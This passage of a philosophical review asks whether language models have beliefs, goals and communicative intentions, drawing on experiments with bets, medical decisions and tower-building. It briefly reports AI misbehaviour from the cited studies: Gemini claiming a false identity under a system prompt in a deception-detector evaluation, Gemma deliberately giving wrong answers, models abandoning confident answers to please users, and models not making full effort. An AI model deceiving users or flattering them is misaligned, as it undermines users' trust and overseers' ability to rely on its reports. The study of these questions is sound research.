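But finding a mechanism can also support an intentional explanation instead of replacing it, depending on what the mechanism is. If Haiku planned to end its line with "rabbit", then something in the model should represent that word early on, and removing that representation should change the words leading up to the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues found both. If they had found no trace of "rabbit" until the end of the line, the same research would have counted against planning.

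Chalmers has built on this idea by proposing propositional interpretability, a research programme that aims to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions. Millière and Buckner describe it as looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which leave out features specific to human belief and desire. Researchers could then study these attitudes without first settling whether language models have minds like ours.

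The rhyme experiment does not fully explain the planned rhyme, because it identifies a concept, "rabbit", and not a proposition. A full explanation would have to identify something like the proposition that this line will end in "rabbit", and show that the model treats it as a goal rather than as a prediction about someone else's poem.

In a reply to critics in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, Futrell and Mahowald defend the possibility that nothing inside a model corresponds neatly to one belief. Their main subject is whether language models can teach us about grammar, but they rely on Dennett's idea of real patterns and use belief as an example. You believe that the moon isn't made of cheese, but you may never have thought about it, so there was probably no separate state in your head with that content. Attributing the belief to you still helps to predict what you will say. Futrell and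 Mahowald think a pattern can be real and explain behaviour without matching any single mechanism.

Nefdt and Ladyman suggest that Futrell and Mahowald have the idea of real patterns somewhat backwards. In the Game of Life, simple rules produce complicated patterns, whereas Futrell and Mahowald describe a neat theory of grammar on top of a messy brain or network. Futrell and Mahowald reply that beliefs and desires are also real patterns on Dennett's view, and what underlies them is notoriously complicated.

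The same contrast helps explain why the robots are a poor analogy for language models. A Didabot is more like the Game of Life, since we can state its rule in a sentence and describing it in terms of wishes saves us no effort. A language model has billions of weights, and nobody can predict its answers by reading through them. Describing it in terms of beliefs could save a lot of effort if the description predicts the answers correctly. Such a description is worth trying because the network is so complex, but that complexity isn't evidence that the description is true.

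Another commentator, Millière, expects mechanistic research to show in detail which procedures networks use. Futrell and Mahowald also welcome this research but doubt that the answers will be so clean. They warn that a flexible enough method can find structure that isn't there. They also think it unfair to require a circuit that carries out a function exactly, because human brains would fail that standard too. A representationalist could agree and accept a state that is spread across many units and works only approximately, as long as it has the right content and effects.

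Friedman and Duede think researchers should study behaviour first and use it to guide the search for mechanisms. In their example from neuroscience, scientists studied how weakly electric fish respond to electrical signals by applying signals to the whole body. By watching the fish hunt, the scientists learned that such signals mostly came from other fish, while signals from prey reached a much smaller area of the body. When they applied signals to a small area, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

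The rhyme experiment partly supports this advice. Lindsey and colleagues knew what to look for because the model's couplets rhymed and made sense. But they couldn't tell from the couplets whether the model had planned them, and their guess turned out to be wrong when they looked inside the model. Telling belief from acceptance would likewise require studying both the model's behavior and its internal states. Researchers would have to vary the evidence given to the model in some conversations and the practical stakes in others, and see whether the internal state and the model's answers changed together.

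## How well beliefs and goals predict what language models do

Programmers often explain a language model's mistakes by what it thinks. In an example from *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a user decides that Gemini, Google's language model, is confused because it thinks the project uses one Python tool when the project uses another. The user adds the correct tool's name to the prompt and tries again.

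If attributing a belief or goal to a language model helps a user get a better next answer, the attribution has been useful in the way Dennett requires. But people tend to remember the guesses that worked, and premise 1 of the interpretationist argument requires reliable success in many situations. Researchers can test much of that reliability from a model's answers alone.

### One number behind sixteen answers

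Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas. A kidney case is a patient's profile from a US health survey, and the model isn't told whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. A Werewolf case is the transcript of an unfinished game in which most players try to find out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the model isn't told whether a certain player is one. The remaining cases are survey experiments from social science, and the model isn't told whether one group of participants gave higher answers on average than the other.

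The researchers used 16 prompts for every case. In one case, the patient was a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure. One prompt asked for the probability that he had the disease, a second asked how likely this was on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and a third asked which of five ranges contained the probability. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen him.

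If a model believes to degree 0.25 that the man is ill, that belief should affect all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder therefore assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, influences all of a model's answers about a given case. Nobody can observe z, but an observer can estimate it from some of the answers and use the estimate to predict the others. If the model has no settled view on whether the man is ill, the estimate won't help.

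For a yes-or-no decision j, the formula is

logit Pr(yes) = αⱼ + βⱼ · logit(z), with βⱼ > 0.

The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p/(1 − p). The number βⱼ sets how strongly the decision depends on the belief, and αⱼ shifts the point at which the model's answers change from mostly no to mostly yes. Smolin and Wilder estimated these numbers separately for each model and area, and tested the predictions on a fifth of the cases, which they had held back. They also assumed that a model's stated probabilities are scattered around the hidden number z, which ties z to the probability scale.

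Without such restrictions, the hypothesis would be nearly empty. Thirteen yes-or-no decisions can come out in 2¹³ = 8,192 ways. We could number these patterns and let z be the pattern's number divided by 8,192. z would then determine every decision, but only because it encodes the answers. We would learn no more by calling it a belief than by saying that Dennett's lectern wants to stay in Oxford. Requiring βⱼ to be positive excludes such codes, because a higher z must then always make the model more likely to treat the patient as ill. Predicting withheld answers also guards against them, since nobody could work out the code without seeing all 13.

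Smolin and Wilder also tried looser versions, one with a second hidden number and one with more flexible curves. Neither predicted the answers noticeably better.

### The same decision in three forms

Twelve of the 13 decisions belong to matched sets of three. In one form, the model has to say whether to accept a bet that gains r points if the patient has kidney disease and loses 1 point if not. If p is the probability of disease, the expected gain is

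p · r − (1 − p) = p(r + 1) − 1,

which is positive when p is above 1/(r + 1). With r = 2, the cut-off is a third. A model with a belief of 0.4 should accept, because the expected gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 = 0.2. With a belief of 0.25 it should refuse, because 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 = −0.25.

The prompt can also present the same decision as a threshold, telling the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%. The model should then screen at 40% but not at 25%.

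It can also be given as a comparison of errors, where failing to screen a sick patient is twice as bad as screening a healthy one. If the model's belief that a patient is sick is 0.4, not screening has an expected loss of 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and screening has an expected loss of 0.6, so the model should screen. At 0.25, the losses are 0.5 and 0.75, so it should not.

Smolin and Wilder used four values of r. The table works out the expected gain from each bet for three possible beliefs.

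| Gain if the patient is ill (r) | Accept if the belief is above | Expected gain at 0.4 | At 0.25 | At 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 0.2 | −0.25 | −0.76 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.0 | 0.25 | −0.6 |
| 9 | 10% | 3.0 | 1.5 | −0.2 |
| 19 | 5% | 7.0 | 4.0 | 0.6 |

If a model accepts the bet with r = 4 but refuses the one with r = 2, it acts as if its belief were between 20% and 33.3%. We can then predict that it will screen this patient if the threshold is 20% but not if it is 33.3%.

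Real answers are less tidy. To predict a form of decision that they hadn't used in fitting the formula, Smolin and Wilder put the cut-off τ into it directly:

logit Pr(yes) = α + β[logit(z) − logit(τ)].

Suppose α is 0 and the cut-off is a third. If β is 10, a model with a belief of 0.4 says yes about 95% of the time, and one with a belief of 0.25 says yes about 2% of the time. If β is 1, the figures are 57% and 40%, so knowing the belief hardly helps predict the decision.

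### Capable models and weak ones

The main measure of success was concordance, which is how often the prediction correctly ordered two cases to which a model had given different answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. For the capable models, concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95, whether Smolin and Wilder predicted decisions from probability judgements or the reverse. The predictions accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers.

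Less capable models scored much lower. Their decisions usually moved in the right direction as the estimated belief rose, but weakly and noisily, while the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a definite point. The weaker models also often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to take the equivalent action in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that this framing effect could be risk aversion, which needn't be irrational. The effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

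Smolin and Wilder fitted their formula on two of the areas and then used it in the third, where they still had to estimate each belief from some of the model's answers. They also fitted it on two forms of decision and predicted the remaining form. For the most capable models, the predicted order was almost perfect, and the predictions accounted for about 60% to 80% of the variation. Perhaps a model just recommends screening for older patients, in which case the patient's age would predict its answers about kidneys without any reference to belief. Smolin and Wilder didn't measure how well a rule like that would do. But a rule about age couldn't be applied to finding a werewolf, so someone who avoided talk of belief would need a new rule for each area.

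For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive success of all the other answers combined, so users can find out what such a model believes without asking 16 questions. For weak models, the share was much lower.

These results are good evidence that capable models have quasi-beliefs in Chalmers's sense, at least about matters like these, but they don't show why a model's answers agree. Smolin and Wilder asked the models to reason before answering, so a model may have estimated the probability afresh each time and compared it with the cut-off in that prompt. Its answers would then agree because the same procedure, applied to the same facts, tends to give similar results. An interpretationist can call that a belief, but a representationalist would first want to know whether one internal state is responsible, and Smolin and Wilder didn't examine the networks.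 They accept that a sceptic could grant all their findings and still deny that the models believe anything.

The range of situations is also narrow. Every question concerns something that is either true or false, and the model makes one decision and stops. A doctor's belief that a patient is ill would have effects beyond her first decision, such as which tests she ordered next and how she interpreted them. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* found that several leading models became more overconfident about succeeding as they worked through tasks with many steps, so the results may not hold for longer tasks.

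### From evidence to belief

Dennett's method starts by working out what a system ought to believe, given what it has had a chance to learn. Smolin and Wilder skip this step and instead estimate the model's belief from its answers. Their results therefore support predicting a model's actions from its beliefs, but not predicting its beliefs from the evidence available to it.

The usual standard for the missing step is Bayes' rule, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a degree of belief. Suppose someone thinks a patient has a 20% chance of being ill, so the odds are 1 to 4. A test then gives a result that is three times as likely in sick people as in healthy ones. The odds should become 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%.

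In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far language models depart from Bayes' rule and compared several methods of getting a model to take in evidence. Some methods led to nearly Bayesian changes of belief. With others, the models seemed to use a learned rule of thumb, which often did better on the task than exact Bayesian calculation.

This can happen because Bayes' rule, though the correct way to combine probabilities, gives good results only if the probabilities that go into it are good. If a model greatly overestimates how reliable a medical test is, applying the rule exactly will carry the error into the conclusion, and a more cautious update may end up closer to the truth. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models' probabilistic picture of the world is partly wrong. An observer who assumed perfect rationality would then mispredict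 what such a model comes to believe, even when the model gets the right answer.

The beliefs that a model reports in different conversations often break basic rules of probability, according to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026). Under these rules, the probabilities of all the possible outcomes should add up to 1. A patient can't be more likely to have both kidney disease and diabetes than to have kidney disease. And an event should keep the same probability when we describe it in other words. Stronger models mostly followed such rules within a single conversation, but models failed to update their beliefs accurately without reasoning.

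Larger models seem to be more consistent in this way. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) cites earlier studies in which they broke the rules of logic and probability less often than smaller models.

### Saying one thing and betting on another

Other researchers have found models acting against their stated beliefs. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, asked seven models about future events, such as whether any of three AI companies would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then showed the models prediction market odds and told them to bet in line with their beliefs.

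If a model gives an event a 60% chance and the market gives it 80%, the model should bet against the event, because the market's odds are too high by the model's estimate. In a warm-up with a fair coin, all but one of the models chose the right side every time. On the real questions, no model's bets matched its own confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models often bet on the wrong side more than half the time.

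The models' bets were consistent, though. Pal and colleagues told the models to maximise their money in one version and the logarithm of their money in another, and the sides they chose in the two versions had a correlation of around 90%. Something steady seems to have guided the bets, but it wasn't the confidence that the researchers had measured. Perhaps some models backed the outcome that seemed more likely and ignored the price. The warm-up wouldn't have revealed this mistake, because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

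In another experiment, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. A model that acts on its confidence should search more often when it is less confident. Most models did, but the correlation was only moderate, and for some combinations of model and confidence measure it was close to zero. When Pal and colleagues told models that their answers were wrong, the models sometimes gave up answers they were highly confident in and defended ones they had little confidence in.

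How well calibrated a model was had little to do with whether it acted on its confidence, with an average correlation of only 0.17. In a well-calibrated model, for example, about 70% of the things it calls 70% likely turn out to be true.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9. Answering is then worthwhile only if one is more than 90% sure. The models gave useful reports of their confidence, but they kept answering when the penalties were high and lost heavily. They would have scored much better by abstaining whenever their reported confidence was low.

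This kind of inconsistency is hard to detect without knowing the model's goals. A model that gives a disease a 60% probability but declines to diagnose it may just put a high priority on avoiding false alarms. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) develops two tests that avoid this problem.

One test is whether the stated probability reflects all the relevant information the model has. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in only some of them. If those patients turn out to have the disease more often than the others, the model's decisions must have used information that the 30% left out. The other test is whether the model is more likely to treat patients as ill when its stated probability rises.

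Yamin and colleagues had to assume that what a model wants doesn't vary with the details of each patient. Otherwise, we could explain any decision by saying that the model wanted to make that decision for that patient.

The researchers tested Llama 4 Scout, DeepSeek R1 and two versions of GPT-5, one of which did more reasoning than the other, on four medical tasks. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the decisions contained some information that the stated probabilities lacked, though usually not much for the better models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting disease by an average of about 5% for DeepSeek R1 and for GPT-5 with more reasoning, but by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Decisions clearly shifted in the right direction in nine combinations and clearly went the wrong way at some point in only one.

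The researchers also checked whether the models' stated probabilities were consistent with each other. Suppose a model gives a 50% chance that a patient smokes, a 30% chance of disease if he does, and a 10% chance if he doesn't. It should then give a 20% chance of disease overall. The models often failed tests like this, including models whose decisions fitted their stated probabilities well.

### How both sets of results can hold

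Bryan Wilder co-wrote both the study with the hidden number and the one by Yamin and colleagues. The two studies' results are compatible, partly because a belief can predict actions well even if the model reports it on the wrong scale.

Suppose a model says that an event is 60% likely but refuses a bet that gains 2 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. This is inconsistent by the ordinary rules, under which the model should accept at any probability above a third. But if the model always accepts this bet when it says at least 75% and always refuses when it says less, we can predict its decisions perfectly from its stated probabilities, much as a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too heavy still shows which of two people weighs more. Smolin and Wilder's main formula allows for this, because each prompt has its own αⱼ and βⱼ. They suggest that weaker models may have degrees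 of belief without holding them directly as probabilities.

A shifted scale can't explain everything, because in the experiments with trivia and users' challenges, Pal and colleagues only checked whether models searched more, or gave in more, as their confidence fell. This pattern was often weak. The difference in models probably matters too. Pal and colleagues tested models released in 2024 and 2025, three of them fairly small, and the weaker models in Smolin and Wilder's study weren't very coherent either. But capability probably isn't the whole explanation, since Gemini 2.5 Pro was sometimes less consistent than much smaller models.

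How well a model's confidence predicts its actions also depends on how researchers measure that confidence. Pal and colleagues scored the agreement between confidence and action on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average was 0.47 when they read confidence from the model's token probabilities, 0.61 when they used how often it repeated an answer, and 0.36 when they asked it directly. Methods that disagree this much can't all be good measures of the confidence the model acts on. Pal and colleagues think poor measurement may explain part of the gap between confidence and action. They also consider it plausible that some models have no fixed confidence to measure.

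This problem affects Smolin and Wilder's work less because they don't identify the belief with any one answer. A single answer may be inaccurate, and combining several removes some of the error. Yamin and colleagues, by contrast, tested the stated probability itself, so they could find small failures that hardly affect predictions.

Obeying the laws of probability is a further requirement, which people don't meet either. Someone may say that her train is probably late, then give chances of it being late and on time that don't add up to 100%. We can still predict from her belief that she will have another coffee. Premise 1 doesn't require perfect coherence, but incoherence limits how precise an attribution can be. We may be justified in saying that a model thinks a patient is fairly likely to be ill, but not that it believes this to degree 0.6.

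### Beliefs that change with the prompt

Smolin and Wilder kept the description of each case the same and changed only the question. A model's apparent beliefs can be much less stable when the description changes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda used the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini then claimed to be Qwen, and the researchers had great difficulty getting it to stop. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect.

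The researchers think the prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its claim false but honest. The claim looks like a lie because Gemini normally identifies itself correctly, but calling it one assumes that Gemini keeps the same belief about itself from one conversation to the next.

Another prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House. After an incident, the president asked whether everything was secure. Gemini assured the president that it was, but also described its own posture and steady gaze, as a novelist might. When the researchers asked what job the person who wrote such prompts probably had, Gemini very often guessed AI research or AI safety. In experiments with such prompts, telling the model that it could stop roleplaying almost always led it to identify itself as Gemini again.

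If Gemini believed that it was a guard, that remark should only have confused it, so "it believes it is writing fiction" predicts this behaviour better. With the Qwen prompt, "it believes it is Qwen" seems to predict the behaviour better. The evidence isn't conclusive, because asking a model who wrote a prompt may itself make the model suspicious of the prompt. But the two cases show how an observer could distinguish a changed belief from a performance, by trying things to which a believer and an actor would respond differently.

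A model's choices can also change when it doesn't write them down. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* describes a version of Twenty Questions in which the model secretly picks a target and answers yes or no to the user's guesses. The models had difficulty keeping the same target, and their apparent choice shifted between turns. A person who says "I've thought of something" normally has something definite in mind, but the same statement from a language model is a poor basis for predicting its later answers, because the text of the conversation doesn't record which target it picked.

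The deception paper gives another reason why it is hard to attribute beliefs to a model. If we know two of the three among an agent's beliefs, desires and actions, we can often work out the third. We can usually guess that an animal wants food or safety, so we can infer some of its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, we may be unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. In a pure conversation, its only actions are further statements, so we can't check what it says against other kinds of action.

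Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong answer when a user asked a multiple-choice question about viruses, said that the right answer would help them make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. This looks like an attempt to deceive the user. But Gemma then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan, and someone who wanted to deceive wouldn't announce it. Two combinations of beliefs and desires fit what it wrote. Perhaps Gemma wanted both to refuse and to obey the instruction to give one letter, and compromised. Or perhaps it did want to deceive, but couldn't suppress its habit of adding explanations.

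### How hard a model tries to reach a goal

In most of Smolin and Wilder's decisions, the prompt supplied the goal in the form of points, costs or a threshold. Everitt and colleagues looked at how fully a model pursues a goal that someone has given it. A low score on a task doesn't answer this question, since the model may have done its best and lacked the ability. They therefore compare the model's result with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

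goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

A score of 1 means that the model made full use of its abilities, and a score of 0 means that it did no better than chance.

In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower out of two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so a tower of two random blocks averages 15 cm. Suppose a model could average 17 cm if it measured the blocks as carefully as it can, but it actually averages 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.75.

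The model can measure any block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 measurements is off by only about 0.2 cm. Everitt and colleagues tested how well a model could measure by giving it the separate task of estimating one block's height. They then used its errors to simulate how good a tower it would build if it measured equally well in the larger task.

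The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. No model was fully goal-directed on the tower task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close enough that the shortfall might be due to chance. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the task than when it was the whole task.

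In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro had to build two towers of equal height. It measured each of five blocks once, and three of the readings were over 10 cm, taller than any block could be. It wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it didn't take any more and built poor towers.

The models did better on other tasks. When Everitt and colleagues gave them the heights of the blocks and asked them to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible, several models made full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored very high at building the towers, even though the environment sometimes replaced their actions with random ones and inserted Wikipedia passages to distract them.

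Saying that a model "wants to build the tallest tower" is useful, but it leads us to expect more measuring than the models do. We could explain the difference by adding that a model also wants to finish quickly, but we would need separate evidence for that desire. It is plausible, since developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and complete tasks promptly, as Everitt and colleagues point out. But if we could add a desire whenever a prediction failed, we could also have defended the claim that the Didabot wants a heap.

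The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the main tasks, so how hard a model tries seems to be a fairly stable trait. In a test where a tower kept collapsing and the model could either rebuild it or give up, the order was also similar, except for the Gemini models. Someone who had seen a model cut corners on one task could therefore make a reasonable guess about how it would behave on another.

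Everitt and colleagues also found that telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers somewhat, while telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measuring ability would have allowed.

Everitt and colleagues read the models' written reasoning and found that they nearly always understood what to do. This is evidence against the objection that models do worse on the larger task because they lack the ability to see how its parts fit together, and not because they lack effort. The length of the text in the larger task didn't explain the decline either. A more serious limitation is that the study excluded models that reason at length before answering, because they often made up the environment's replies. The scores may be a poor guide to newer models, most of which reason this way. The measure also covers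 only the goal in the prompt, so it can't show whether a model has goals of its own.

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) reports that written reasoning makes models more like people in how they accumulate evidence and turn beliefs into choices, but that they still gather information differently from people. This suggests that reasoning does not remove their weakness in seeking information. For now, someone who attributes a goal to a language model can more safely expect it to make sensible use of the information it has than to look for what is missing.

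## Whether language models intend what they say, and which entity would

In the experiments with bets and towers, the prompt specified a goal for the model, but in ordinary conversation nobody specifies one. If a user asks whether lilies are safe for cats and a chatbot replies that they are poisonous, most people would say the chatbot warned the user. People who warn someone normally mean to. If the chatbot's reply was a warning in that sense, something must have intended it, but it isn't obvious what.

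### What it takes to tell someone something

In a 1957 article called "Meaning", the philosopher Paul Grice compared telling people things with other ways of getting them to believe things. Suppose I leave a man's handkerchief near a murder scene, intending to make a detective suspect him. I haven't told her anything, and the trick will fail if she works out what I am doing. If I say "He did it" instead, I want her to realise that I am trying to convince her, and I expect this to be part of her reason for believing me.

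A communicative intention in Grice's sense has three parts. The speaker intends the hearer to believe something, intends her to recognise that intention, and intends her to form the belief because she recognises it. This is more demanding than intending an outcome in Bratman's sense or according to the counterfactual tests, because the outcome has to come about through the hearer's recognition of the intention. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, leaves aside the second and third parts because he thinks language models have no communicative intentions of any kind.

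Frankish relies on J. L. Austin's distinction between saying something, what a speaker does *in* saying it, and what a speaker does *by* saying it. If I say "Your hat is on fire", I inform you in saying so, and I may alarm you by saying so. He grants that language models say things but denies that they inform, advise or warn anyone.

### Many beliefs and one desire

Frankish adopts Dennett's view of belief because it gives language models the best chance of having mental states. To illustrate the view, he asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It answered that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in 1850 in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv. Frankish then asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, where the bride was, and whether Berdychiv had any emotional significance for him. ChatGPT answered that Balzac was not in Rome, that the bride was also in Berdychiv, and that the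 town mattered to him because he married a woman he loved there. Finally, Frankish asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to visit the town where her favourite author married. ChatGPT answered that she should go to Berdychiv.

Anyone who supposed that the model believed Balzac married in Berdychiv could have predicted the gist of these answers, though not their wording. The answers also fit common knowledge about weddings, for example that the bride and groom both have to be there. In another trial the model answered Paris, so the belief wasn't entirely stable. Still, Frankish concludes that it would be equally useful to attribute millions of other beliefs to the model.

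The example comes from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, in which a character reads the fact about Balzac aloud from a newspaper. Dennett used it to illustrate what he called an opinion, a sentence that people would bet on in a quiz even if they hardly understood it. Frankish thinks a model's beliefs are rather like opinions in this sense, because they guide only the text it goes on to produce.

A belief about Balzac doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to speak, so the model also needs a desire. Dennett's method attributes to a system the desires it ought to have, given its needs. People need to cooperate, so they want to inform and persuade each other. But Frankish can't find any need that a language model would satisfy by informing him about Balzac. It doesn't have to sustain or reproduce itself, and its conversations leave its weights unchanged.

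Frankish compares a language model to a chess computer, which has no need to win and gets no enjoyment from playing. To treat the computer as a rational agent, we must attribute to it at least a desire to play chess. Frankish proposes that language models want to play what he calls the chat game. It has one player, who receives text from an unknown source and has to reply as a cooperative speaker would. The replies should be informative, truthful, relevant and clear, unless an instruction changes the rules, for example by asking for fiction or verse. On this view, when the model told Frankish that Balzac married in Berdychiv, it did so because it wanted to play this game and believed that this was a good move.

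Frankish considers whether we could say instead that the model wants to predict the next word. To predict its answers about Balzac that way, we would have to attribute a great many detailed beliefs about word sequences to it, and we would gain little compared with studying how it works. He also considers whether people might only be playing the chat game. This might be the simplest account of them too if we looked only at what they say. But what they say is connected to everything else they do, and to predict all of that we need to attribute many more desires to them.

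### Whether the argument survives feedback and long tasks

A language model doesn't need to play the chat game or to inform people, so Frankish's appeal to needs doesn't favour attributing one desire over the other. We can predict the model's replies by attributing only the desire to play, which is a good reason to favour that desire but has nothing to do with needs. Goldstein and Lederman's summary of interpretationism in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025), which Smolin and Wilder quote, mentions only how well beliefs and desires predict a system's actions, not what the system needs. By this standard, a model wants to inform people if that desire predicts its behaviour better than a desire to play.

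In a simple chat, attributing either desire yields nearly the same predictions. If a user misunderstands an answer, a speaker who wants to inform her will correct her, and so will a good player of the chat game.

Frankish thinks that training by feedback only makes models better at the game and doesn't give them a desire to help, even though people reward helpful answers. We could reply that people also have desires that don't serve their present needs. A woman may want to warn a stranger about a loose step although she will never see him again, partly because helping others benefited her ancestors. If a history of this kind is enough for a desire, a model's training is enough too, because rewards for helpful answers shaped its weights. As with Gauci's robots, this history may give the model only a function and not a desire, but its lack of present needs no longer counts against its having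 a desire.

Feedback can also teach a model to please people instead of informing them. Pal and colleagues found that some models gave up confident answers because a user objected. Attributing a desire for approval to these models predicts this behavior better than attributing a desire to inform or to follow the chat game's rule about truthfulness.

Long tasks are a bigger problem for Frankish because an agent's words are connected to its other actions, as people's are. Suppose an agent writes that a test failed because a file is missing, then creates the file and runs the test again. If it believed only that writing this was a good move in a conversation, we would have no reason to expect it to create the file. We can predict its actions much better by supposing that it believes the file is missing and wants the test to pass.

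That desire concerns a program, though, not a hearer. We would have better evidence of a communicative desire if an agent asked a question in order to use the answer. Suppose it asks the user which of two databases to delete, waits, and deletes the one she names. If we assume that the agent wants to know which one she means, we can predict both the question and what it does next. Researchers could test whether it wants to know by putting the answer in a file that it reads first. An agent that asks in order to find out should then skip the question, while one that has merely learned to ask before deleting things would ask anyway.

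In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) think it is natural to describe agents that write software in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions, because these agents break a large goal into smaller ones and revise their plans when something fails. But they also see three complications. Users set an agent's goals, each session starts from nothing, and the agent's behaviour reflects pretraining, later training, and the developer's and user's instructions all at once, with no clear ranking of goals to unite them.

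The first complication isn't decisive, because employees also take their goals from others and still intend to reach them. The second depends on the software around the model, which can carry notes from one session to the next, as it did for the agents in the simulated town. The third is more serious. If an agent's behaviour comes from a patchwork of competing influences, we might not be able to predict it well from any single set of desires.

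Cappelen and Dever draw the much bolder conclusion in *Going Whole Hog* (2025) that language models have beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from the observation that these models answer questions and make suggestions. They argue that anyone who answers a question knows something, and therefore believes something, and that anyone who acts has intentions. They do not first choose a theory of what beliefs, desires and intentions are.

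Frankish would reject Cappelen and Dever's starting point, since he thinks models only make moves that look like answers and suggestions. They can reply that "ChatGPT answered my question" is an ordinary report and that he needs a theory to deny it. But people say just as readily that the robot tidied the room, and we have seen that this can be true in one sense even if the robot didn't intend to tidy it. Likewise, "answered" may mean that the model produced the text the user was looking for, which doesn't imply that it meant to tell her anything.

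### Whether the words mean anything without an intention

Frankish grants that a model makes meaningful statements. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) deny this in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal, and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Her listeners can see that it is a cricket bat and assume she is talking about that, but most people would judge that what she said was false. If that judgment is right, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though nobody could have guessed it.

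Many other words work similarly. If Sita says that five-year-old Malik is "quite tall", she means tall for his age, and what she says can be true although he is only 130 cm tall. If she says there is something in the boot, she may mean footwear or part of a car, depending on whether she is speaking Canadian or British English. Hattiangadi and Schoubye generalise from the last case. They argue that any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something has to connect a speaker's words to the conventions of one of them. They think this takes an intention.

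They don't require the speaker to think about conventions. A child can talk without having the concept of a convention. An implicit intention is enough, and Sita has one if her thought about the flying mammal explains why she says "bat".

To support the second premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that a language model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The vector for "bat" is the same whether the text is about animals or cricket, so it can't determine which kind of bat the model means. They add that training teaches a model only which tokens follow which, and that the same kind of network can learn to process images or proteins.

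The point about "bat" holds only for the first step in the network. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that each layer then replaces a word's vector with a weighted combination of the vectors around it, so "bank" soon has a different vector in a text about rivers than in one about money. Researchers have also found internal features that affect which word a model writes, as in the experiment on planned rhymes. If a model writes "bat" because of a state that stands for the animal and not the sports equipment, it comes close to meeting Hattiangadi and Schoubye's condition for an implicit intention. They could still deny that the state is about animals, but they would need a different argument from the one about the first vector.

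Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the text seems meaningful by comparing it to a trail in the sand. If an ant happens to leave a trail in the shape of a sentence about a bat, a person may read it as a sentence while knowing that nobody wrote it. Readers treat a chatbot's replies the same way, pretending that a competent speaker of English produced them. Someone who asks whether any mammals can fly and gets a reply about a bat takes "bat" to mean the animal, because that makes the reply relevant and probably true. They call this ersatz meaning, and they agree that people can learn from it.

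Grindrod thinks a model's words have meaning even if the model has no intentions. People may have needed intentions to establish linguistic conventions, but it doesn't follow that everyone who uses a convention needs the same intentions. He supports this with two theories of language.

Gareth Evans distinguished producers from consumers of a name. Producers know the person it names and add to what the community knows about him, while consumers rely on information from others. Today everyone is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod suggests that language models are consumers of every name they use, which would explain how they can talk about things they never encounter. However, Evans required a speaker to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, and Grindrod drops this requirement.

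The second theory is Millikan's. She thinks words have functions for much the same reason hearts do. People keep using declarative sentences because these tend to produce true beliefs, which benefits both speakers and hearers. A new use of a word has the word's meaning if the word's function helps explain why someone, or something, reproduced it. The ant's trail fails this test because its shape is a coincidence. Grindrod argues that a language model's output passes because training made the model sensitive to the reasons people use a word where they do. He admits that words such as "that" remain a problem, since what they refer to often depends on pointing or on what people can see.

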